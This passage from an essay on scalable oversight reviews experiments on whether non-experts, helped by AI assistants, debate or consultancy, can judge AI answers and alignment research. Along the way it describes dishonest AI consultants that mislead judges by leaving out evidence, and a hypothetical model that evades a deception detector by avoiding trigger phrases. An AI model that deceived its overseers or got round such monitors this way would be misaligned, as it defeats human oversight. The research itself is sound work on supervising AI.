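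Conversation length isn't conclusive evidence either, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, even when people question the assistant skilfully. A better test would compare each participant's assisted answer with the one they would have given alone, but Bowman and colleagues used different questions with and without the assistant. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, on subjects that few participants knew, assisted people did slightly worse than the model alone.

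If the rule explains the MMLU result, the advantage won't last as assistants improve. Under the same assumptions, a team's lead over its assistant is the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the assistant's error rate. For a person who knows 43% of the answers, the lead is 18 points when the assistant is 57% accurate, four points when it is 90% accurate, and less than half a point when it is 99% accurate. The lead would probably shrink faster than this, because a better model's remaining mistakes will tend to be on questions the person can't answer either.

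The substitution claim has this problem from the start, because non-experts know almost none of the answers to questions that require knowledge of alignment research. The rule therefore gives them no lead over even a mediocre assistant. They could beat it only by judging its work well, and the MMLU result may reflect very little such judgment.

### When the assistant knows more

With newer models, the human contribution can be very small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had members of the public and GPT-5-mini answer the same questions separately. Software then chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was. The people got 49.9% right by majority vote, the model got 68.9%, and the best combination got 69.3%. The study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain over the model alone is real.

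Choosing between the model's answers and the people's could have gained little, because the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect choice would have scored about 78%. The model's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were, and didn't predict them at all on the three sets of questions about detecting deception. The material included hard QuALITY questions, on which individuals scored 51.5%, close to what Bowman's participants scored alone. On these questions GPT-5-mini alone scored 80.6%, more than Bowman's participants averaged with their assistant.

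People can still add something when they have their own way of finding the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences using online research. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% right, and the people got 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, it got 60.5% right and the people got 71.3%, so using the people's verdict for only those sentences raised the total to 89.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well and because the AI and the people made somewhat different mistakes. New alignment results are harder to check this way because there is often nowhere to look up whether they are sound.

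None of these experiments tested experts on the same questions. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) includes expert scores for four sets of difficult biology questions, and novices with access to several chat models beat the experts on three of them. The experts could search the internet but had no chat models and only 15–30 minutes per question.

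The models often did better without the novices, so these results support the substitution claim less than they seem to. Where the novices beat the experts, they may have done little more than pass on a model's answers. On the set where the experts won, the experts scored 33%, the assisted novices 25% and the models alone 49%. The assisted novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, though a few participants had found some of its questions online. Participants were also badly overconfident. Assisted novices who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time.

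### Steering a website specification

All these questions had answers written in advance. Research is more open-ended, and one recent study seems at first to show that non-experts can supervise open-ended work too. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to help non-experts guide a model as it wrote a requirements document, a list of what a finished website should do. They report expert-level documents and an improvement of up to 54%.

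In their method, the user starts with a short request, such as one for a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru. The system splits the job into a tree of smaller decisions and works through them one at a time, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. For the news site, it asked whether to put professionals, politically engaged young people or general readers first. Users can also reply that they don't know or don't care. After each group of questions, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree.

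To score the results, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a requirements document for each of a set of real websites, and treated each document as what the user secretly wanted. The score is the share of those requirements that the new document meets.

| Model writing the document | No questions asked | Free conversation | Guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
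| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% figure is Gemini's improvement from 0.359 after a free conversation to 0.554 with guided choices. But Gemini did worse after a free conversation than when a coding tool wrote the document without asking any questions. Compared with the coding tool's document, guided choices improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by less than 4%.

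In the 37 test cases, the "non-expert" user was another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had access to the target document, and a third model marked the results. Zhou and colleagues hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and that person's scores also rose as the questions went on. No human expert wrote a document for comparison, so the share of the gap closed cannot be calculated.

Even a much larger trial with real users would provide little evidence about the substitution claim, because the score measures how well the model served the user's own wishes. If the owner of a news site says that professionals come first, that answer is correct even if the owner later regrets it, because nobody else has a better claim to know what the owner wants. But whether an experiment detects scheming doesn't depend on what anyone wants. An assistant could break that question into small multiple-choice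 decisions too, but a non-expert would still need to know which choices were correct.

Zhou and colleagues make a related distinction between users who can't specify what they want and users who can't verify the results. Their method mostly addresses the first problem. It could help with the parts of an overseer's job that are about preferences, such as how much risk a company is willing to accept.

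In one conversation, the hired user left some technical decisions to the system. The user was specifying a tool to monitor website speed, and the system asked which regions to cover, how sensitive the alerts should be and how to define "slow". The user asked for global coverage and answered the other two questions with "recommended". That is sensible for a website monitor, but an overseer who did the same would be letting the AI system judge its own work. Zhou and colleagues say their method isn't meant for safety-critical fields that require expert oversight.

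## Deference to an assistant that is usually right

Bowman's participants probably knew about two in five of the MMLU answers themselves, which may be why they beat their assistant. Non-experts who judge alignment research will know far fewer answers themselves. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to that situation, using questions that few people can answer without training and a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

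People whose AI assistant is usually right have good reason to trust it, but two well-known biases can make them trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias may keep a reviewer from ever looking for the flaw in an AI system's experiment. A reviewer who does look may still miss it because of confirmation bias, and become more confident in the experiment after giving too much weight to the evidence in its favour.

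### Law, medicine and Lojban

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

The non-experts answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

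Each person's four questions included exactly one that the model had got wrong, making 192 in all. People answered 72 of those correctly, but to score 71% overall, they must have got about 103 questions wrong that the model had got right. The difference accounts for the four points they lost.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the model | 473 | 120 |
| Person disagreed with the model | 103 | 72 |

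People disagreed with the model in about 175 cases and were right in 41% of them. If they had chosen at random which questions to disagree on, they would have been right 25% of the time, so they had some sense of when the model was wrong. But with two options, disagreeing improves accuracy only if the disagreements are right more than half the time.

Even the 41% slightly overstates how well participants did. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model had supported the correct answer, although it had got the question wrong when they tested it beforehand. Four people seemed to have chosen the right option by accident. In 40 conversations the participant had shown more skill, for example by getting the model to contradict itself or piecing the answer together from several replies.

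Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments helped on the questions that the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the rest. However, each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers. The other group had more confidence in the model, which was right three times out of four.

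### Twenty minutes of online research

The first experiment gave people seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source, which is a poor test of careful checking, so the second gave them more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read a long answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They weren't allowed to use chatbots.

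Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed by a single word, which GPT-4 said meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The first two items on the list were to look up those two Lojban words. It is hard to imagine better help for a non-expert, since the list identified the one fact that mattered and a dictionary could settle it.

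Yet people with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. Most of the lists were less useful than the one for the funeral question. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert, although every list that came with a wrong answer had at least one such suggestion. A non-expert may struggle to tell which suggestions are the helpful ones.

People without the list also had similar scores, which typically differed from the group's average by about two questions out of 48. That average was almost exactly 36, the score anyone would get by accepting every answer.

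Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a second wave of the experiment where participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people's confidence in the conclusion rose whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. This mistake is easy to make because a long answer can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. Similarly, someone reading a report on an alignment experiment can confirm that the code runs, the numbers match the logs and the cited papers exist, and still not know whether the test measured scheming.

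Growing confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove bias, though, because the online material on some hard questions may mislead unbiased readers too. A fairer test would compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, and they weren't part of the randomised experiment. But the pattern is what one would expect if reading the AI's answer first pulls everybody towards the AI's score, which helps poor researchers and holds back good ones. If so, a company might do better to find the good researchers and have them investigate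 before they see the AI's conclusion.

In alignment research, it may not be possible to hide the conclusion from the judge, because a judge deciding whether a model is telling the truth about being aligned already knows what the model will claim. Recchia and colleagues call this an "implicit consultancy effect" and suggest that it could bias a judge under any method of oversight, including debate.

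In the AAAI version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help and that their results are weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. But when they wrote the longer version, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

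### Letting the AI's confidence decide

Google DeepMind's fact-checking project beat its AI system by limiting which questions people answered. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes the project as a kind of sandwich, with the human raters below the AI and expert fact-checkers above it. The aim is for the raters and the AI together to reach the experts' level.

The AI system checks one sentence at a time. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. If that share was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several people who had checked the sentence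 themselves.

This produced the rise from 87.7% to 89.3% described earlier, a gain of about 30 sentences out of 1,918. The gain may be slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

The system used human verdicts on only 280 sentences. The AI decided the other 1,638 by itself, and the published accuracy figures imply that it got about 125 of them wrong, which is more than half of all its mistakes. Better reviewers couldn't have corrected any of these errors.

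### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people better at judging the 280 uncertain sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. They compared nine kinds of display against giving no help. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy (%) in three of the conditions. The figure of 45 follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
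|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with explanation and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The full display helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so most of the benefit disappeared. People followed the bad advice even though the display included a warning that the verdict could be incorrect. In a separate test, offering people a bonus for accuracy didn't make them rely on the AI less.

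The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is probably because a genuine quotation from a website is still informative when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. People who see only the quotations also have no verdict to accept, so they must draw their own conclusion.

This is a sensible explanation, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Of the nine displays, only the quotations clearly beat no help (p = 0.023). Even if none of the displays worked, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about one in five. The difference between the quotations and the full display could also be luck.

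The benefit didn't last, either. When Jain and colleagues used the quotation display in a larger follow-up, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. But the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that practice may have contributed. A later round suggests that it did, because individuals with no help now got 74.1% of the uncertain sentences right, more than people shown the quotations had earlier. In that round, combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations. The full display, which added the AI's confidence, now made people significantly worse.

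Practice seems to have helped these people at least as much as the best assistant did. This is more encouraging for plans to train more overseers than for plans to do without training.

Jain and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of three trained fact-checkers, so the experts' score is 100% by definition. The untrained people's majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone closed 37% of the gap between that score and the experts', combining the AI with the untrained people closed 45%, and the best result, which was helped by practice, closed 55%. The gap to a single expert is probably smaller, because one trained fact-checker would sometimes disagree with the other two. But the paper doesn't give a score for individual experts, so it can't show that the combination reached their level.

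### Why choosing between answers gains so little

When Xu and colleagues tried the same approach in May 2026 on tasks ranging from specialist science to deception, the 0.4 points they gained came to about four questions out of 952. The reason becomes clear when the questions are divided by who got them right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% |
| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% |

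A method that chooses between two answers can't produce a correct one when both are wrong, as they were on 22.2% of the questions. On another 41.0%, both answers were right, so the choice didn't matter. The people could therefore add at most 8.9 points to accuracy.

A method could gain any of those 8.9 points only by following the people on questions where they were right and the AI was wrong. The AI was right and the people were wrong on 27.9% of the questions, three times as many. Following the people on a random quarter of both groups would have gained about two points and lost seven. A method that can't tell the two groups apart therefore does best by choosing the AI nearly every time, and Xu and colleagues' methods did so on 93–99% of questions.

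The 8.9% of cases where people are right and the AI is wrong also has to shrink as AI systems improve, because it can't exceed the AI's error rate. If the AI is 95% accurate, even a perfect method of choosing between its answer and the person's could add no more than five percentage points.

Help that leads people to new answers can exceed this limit, because people may then correctly answer questions that both they and the AI originally got wrong. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of such help on 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident. The first showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.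 Participants tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

In the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then combined all the answers. This worked fairly well for factual research and long texts. But the final answers to all 17 questions about deception were wrong, while the majority vote of people working alone had got nine right. In a conversation that involved gardening advice, for example, GPT-5-mini wrote smaller questions about the gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

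Seventeen questions are very few, but the failure is natural and would matter a great deal in alignment research. If an assistant breaks "is this model scheming?" into questions about whether the code ran and whether the statistics were right, a non-expert could answer them all correctly without ever considering scheming. Noticing that the important question is missing requires some of the knowledge the assistant was supposed to supply.

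The deception tasks also gave Xu and colleagues their best reason for hope, because people and the AI made different kinds of mistakes. On one set, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. On another, people recognised signs of ordinary fraud, and the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations. A method that could identify the kind of problem could use both sets of strengths, but it would need a better guide than the AI's confidence.

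### When to overrule

All of these experiments turn on how good a person must be at spotting mistakes before it makes sense to overrule the assistant. For questions with two answers, such as whether an experiment is sound, there is a simple rule. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly rejects. Together they score

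a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than *a* only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

To be more accurate than an assistant that is right 75% of the time, a person must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people rejected about 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, a ratio of roughly two, so they were less accurate than their assistant. The required ratio rises to nine for an assistant that is 90% accurate and to 99 for one that is 99% accurate.

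This also explains why Google DeepMind's method depended on sending people only the uncertain sentences. People who saw the quotations were about three times as likely to disagree with a wrong verdict as with a right one. For their disagreements to improve accuracy, that ratio had to exceed 1.5 on the uncertain sentences, where the AI was 60.5% accurate, and about 12 on the rest, where it was about 92% accurate. So they could improve on the AI's verdicts on the uncertain sentences, but would probably have made the rest less accurate.

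The wider evidence fits this. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

A non-expert who can't meet the required ratio will lower accuracy by acting on doubts about the assistant's answers. Accepting every answer keeps the assistant's own accuracy but provides no oversight. Acting on doubts gets steadily worse as assistants improve, because each doubt is more likely to be mistaken.

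The doubts can still be useful if someone else settles them. Suppose participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had passed the 175 or so questions on which they disagreed with the model to an expert who always answered correctly. The final score would have been about 84%, compared with 75% for the model alone and 71% when participants made the final decision. The expert would have read under a quarter of the questions and found that the model was wrong on 41% of them, compared with 25% in a random sample. But the expert would not have seen the model's other 120 mistakes, because participants had agreed with those answers.

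## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

An AI assistant can mislead a non-expert just by leaving something out. Debate is meant to prevent this, because an opponent gains by bringing up whatever the first speaker omitted. In the best-known tests of the idea, two debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story picks an answer.

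The stories come from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman's participants took. The experimenters keep the right answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer. Most of the stories are old science fiction that few people know, so without help judges can rarely do much better than guessing.

Debaters can claim anything about the story, but the software highlights text that they copy from it word for word. The judge can therefore be sure that the highlighted words appear in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. These quotations are the only parts of the story the judge sees directly.

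### Why did Pashkov sell the guns?

Michael and colleagues published a debate about "The Cool War", a comic spy story in which a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. One debater had to argue that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the other that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

The first debater opened by quoting a passage about the Cubans' arrest, where the Cubans claimed that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The second quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% confidence in the second answer, but asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

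In the next round, the first debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The second quoted more of the arms sale and appealed to Cold War history. The judge now gave the scapegoat answer a 60% probability and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The first debater replied with a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car, and pointed out that all the opponent's quotations came from earlier in the story. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

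In a separate session on the same question, a judge faced a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer. The consultant kept returning to the arms sale. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to defend the other answer, the consultant mentioned the arrest but presented it as the capture of Pashkov's partners. The judge also asked for the story's first and last lines. After ten rounds, the judge was back at 50% and the consultant still hadn't mentioned the invoice in the stolen car.

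### Short debates that didn't help

The first experiments of this kind found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to produce a short argument for each answer, supported by one to three passages from the story. They recruited 194 crowdworkers as judges. Judges could look through the story for 90 seconds, so it wasn't completely hidden. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the selected passages, and on the rest they had the story, the passages and the arguments.

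The passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments added nothing. Judges who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

One possible reason was that the two arguments didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, kept only the best 16 of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes for each judgement. The judges got 74.8% of questions right with the passages alone, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences could easily be due to chance. Rewarding judges for declining to answer when they were unsure didn't make the arguments useful either.

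### Competitive debaters

In 2023 Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and could ask questions. They also decided when to end the debate, losing a few points for each extra round, so a debater who lied always risked another reply from the opponent.

The researchers used human debaters as a stand-in for future AI systems that argue better than the models of the time. Nineteen people took part, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

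Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average, so the amount of quoted text can't explain why debate worked better. A dishonest consultant can choose lines that don't hurt their case. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent has a reason to supply it.

Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges got 78% right with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 repeated itself and rarely engaged with its opponent's points, but it was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. An overseer who easily catches today's assistant deceiving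 them therefore shouldn't expect that to last.

The best two judges got all 36 of their debates right, and every judge in the top half scored at least 90%. Many of the mistakes looked avoidable. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could respond to their reasoning.

### AI debaters and human judges

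In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same advantage with AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and a version of the model that couldn't see the story chose the most persuasive one. The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The table compares their accuracy (%) with the results from 2023. The 50% for unaided judges in the first two rows is the accuracy expected from guessing.

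| Study and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Had read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |

With human debaters, debate closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between judges who had no help and people who had read the story. With GPT-4-Turbo it seems to have closed nearly all of it:

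(88 − 60) / (89 − 60) ≈ 97%

This is too generous. The creators of QuALITY measured the 89% on all of their hard questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so they expect people who had read the stories to score above 89%. Debate closed 86% of the gap if such people would score 92.5%, and 70% if they would score 100%. Even 70% is more of the gap than Bowman's participants closed with their chat assistant.

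An AI judge that could read the stories scored 92.5%, which makes the 88% less impressive. A person who accepted that model's answers would probably have beaten the average judge of a debate. Pooling the judgements of up to six people raised accuracy to 95–98%, which would beat the model, but only by a few answers on 47 questions.

The comparison is slightly unfair to debate, because the debaters stand in for AI systems that may lie, and accepting answers from a system that lies is a bad policy. Still, the result is only weak evidence that a judge can improve on a system that is trying to answer correctly.

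Judges also had a fairly good sense of which debates they had misjudged. When they read finished debates without asking questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so if the judges had sent an expert the 35 least confident of every 100 judgements, the expert would have seen about eight of the 12 mistakes. On MMLU, Bowman's group would have sent an expert a much smaller share of its mistakes.

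A company short of trained overseers needs that kind of help. But the help may depend on how the debates work, since Michael's judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

### Why persuasion helped

Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness seems risky, since a persuasive liar is more likely to fool the judge than a clumsy one. Khan and colleagues tested this by making 20 debaters of varying skill from a handful of AI models. They improved some by having them write more drafts, and others by having a model criticise the first attempt. They then ranked the debaters in a tournament by how often each won over an AI judge.

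In debates between two copies of the same debater, the AI judge was more accurate when the debater was more persuasive. In consultancies, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Extra skill helped debaters more when they had the right answer but helped consultants more when they had the wrong one. The researchers suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve at defending false ones.

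Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, but results from human judges show the same pattern. People were less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models. In Michael's experiment, accuracy was higher in debates and lower in consultancies when skilled people replaced GPT-4, though both differences could be due to chance.

Quotations probably explain much of why stronger debaters made judges more accurate. The stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and longer ones. A debater with the right answer usually has better lines to quote, so competing to find lines that impress the judge favours the debater who is right. If jargon or confidence persuaded judges more than evidence did, better debaters might not make them more accurate.

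Khan and colleagues also showed AI judges only part of each debate. The judges were most accurate with the quotations alone, least accurate with the arguments alone, and in between with both. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Both results fit the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that selected passages helped judges but arguments didn't.

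Poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of judges' mistakes in debates. One such debate was about what Paul, an alien, was doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and Paul says he is researching for a meat trust. Paul then asks the narrator the same question, and the narrator says he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted a different reply and attributed it to Paul. A slightly longer quotation that included the narrator's question would have shown which reply was Paul's, but the debater with the right answer repeated the same words for three rounds. The judge gave the wrong answer a 55% probability, partly because the software had highlighted the entire reply about tourists, which confirmed that the words were in the story but not who had spoken them.

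### Missing a document or missing a skill

In these experiments, a non-expert is someone who hasn't read the story. In Michael's study, the same 19 people were both debaters and judges, so a person could be an expert on one story and a non-expert on the next. A non-expert could become an expert by reading about 5,000 words.

The judges already had every skill the questions required. They understood motives, knew that spies lie, and could see that a later event may change the meaning of an earlier one. When the judge saw the line about the invoice, nobody had to explain why leaving the invoice in a stolen car would incriminate the Cubans.

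*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes people who lack information from people who can't process the information they receive. Disclosure helps the first group but may do little for the second. A person with no alignment training is mostly in the second group, since they may be able to read every log file and line of code and still not know what would count as a serious flaw.

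Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, and two AI systems debate whether the experiment supports the claim. One quotes a log showing that the test questions were also in the training data. The log is as decisive as Pashkov's invoice, and a non-expert can probably follow a short explanation of why the overlap ruins the test.

One debater might object that the model has only learned to avoid the phrases that trigger the deception detector. The other might reply that the detector has kept working after similar changes. Both can cite real results. The judge has to decide how similar the earlier cases were, how often detectors fail in this way, and whether the experiment would have revealed such a failure. No single line in the log is enough to answer these questions, and a judge without the relevant concepts may prefer the clearer speaker.

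Michael and colleagues raise a related problem. Some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or the know-how for a specialised task, comes from seeing many examples. Experts may not be able to put it into a few sentences, let alone support it with a quotation. Research taste seems to be knowledge of this kind, and Leike thinks that judging most alignment research requires it.

Signs of the problem appear even in the story debates. In 26% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences from the text. Readers had agreed that the questions in these debates were clear and answerable, unlike many questions in conceptual alignment research.

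Michael and colleagues found that debate helped once the judge could no longer look at the story, but they had also made the debates longer than in the 2022 experiments and let judges ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions, and that extra rounds didn't make AI judges more accurate. The hidden story is therefore a likely reason for the different result, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise interpret the weaker results when judges can see the text as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

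Khan and colleagues also tested debates with no hidden text, in which the judge was a weaker model than the debaters. GPT-4 argued both sides of exam questions, and the judge, Claude 2, did no better than when it answered alone. This is weak evidence about people, because Claude 2 was poor at weighing arguments and debaters defending a wrong answer often revealed that it was wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in debates without a hidden text.

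### Facts a debater can point to

Still, much of what experts know consists of facts that a debater can point out to a non-expert. A trained overseer objects to the file name "scheming_test.py" because of a single fact about how models react to tests. The overseer probably learned that fact from a paper, which a debater could quote. If the debater exaggerated the paper's findings, an equally well-informed opponent would have a reason to object. The judge could therefore learn from the debate the concept that a case requires, without learning the whole field.

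Debaters could offer other kinds of confirmed evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest letting them run code in debates about computer programs, and perhaps propose experiments for the judge to carry out in debates about unsettled science. If two systems disagree about whether a file name changed a model's behaviour, someone can rename the file and run the test again. A non-expert can understand the result, as long as one of the debaters thought of the experiment and nobody can show it was a bad one.

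This defence works best for checking single results, where a mistake often leaves a trace in the code or logs. It works less well for choosing research directions or assessing overall safety, which depend more on how much weight to give each fact.

Trained overseers with a thousand automated experiments to review understand the concepts but have no time to read all the logs, so they are in much the same position as Michael's judges. An opposing debater who finds the few lines that matter could save them a great deal of work. The story experiments are therefore weaker evidence that debate could replace overseers' training than that it could help trained overseers review more research.

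## Debates about code and science before lay judges

Fewer experiments have tested debate on judges who lack knowledge or a skill rather than a text to read, and their results are weaker.

### Weak models in place of people

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first large test, using AI models as judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and most of the judges were weaker models. In three of the nine sets of questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the story experiments. The other six sets covered subjects such as mathematics, code, logic and science, and there the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability.

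Judges did better with debate than with an assigned consultant, but the consultant is a weak baseline, and the judge answering alone is a more useful one. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone.

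Kenton's team read 24 of the debates that their best judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it, whereas in the story debates judges often went wrong because the honest debater had chosen a poor quotation. An overseer with no training could also fail to use a decisive objection that a debater had raised.

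The team also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it preferred. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Judges tended to believe a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent helped them notice wrong answers but also led them to reject more right ones. On these questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with the consultant. By the rule for overruling an assistant, a judge of a system this accurate must be more than five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

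### A critic the judge can check

Two years later, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help a weaker judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of debater and judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no real difference.

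In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge less likely to do its own checking.

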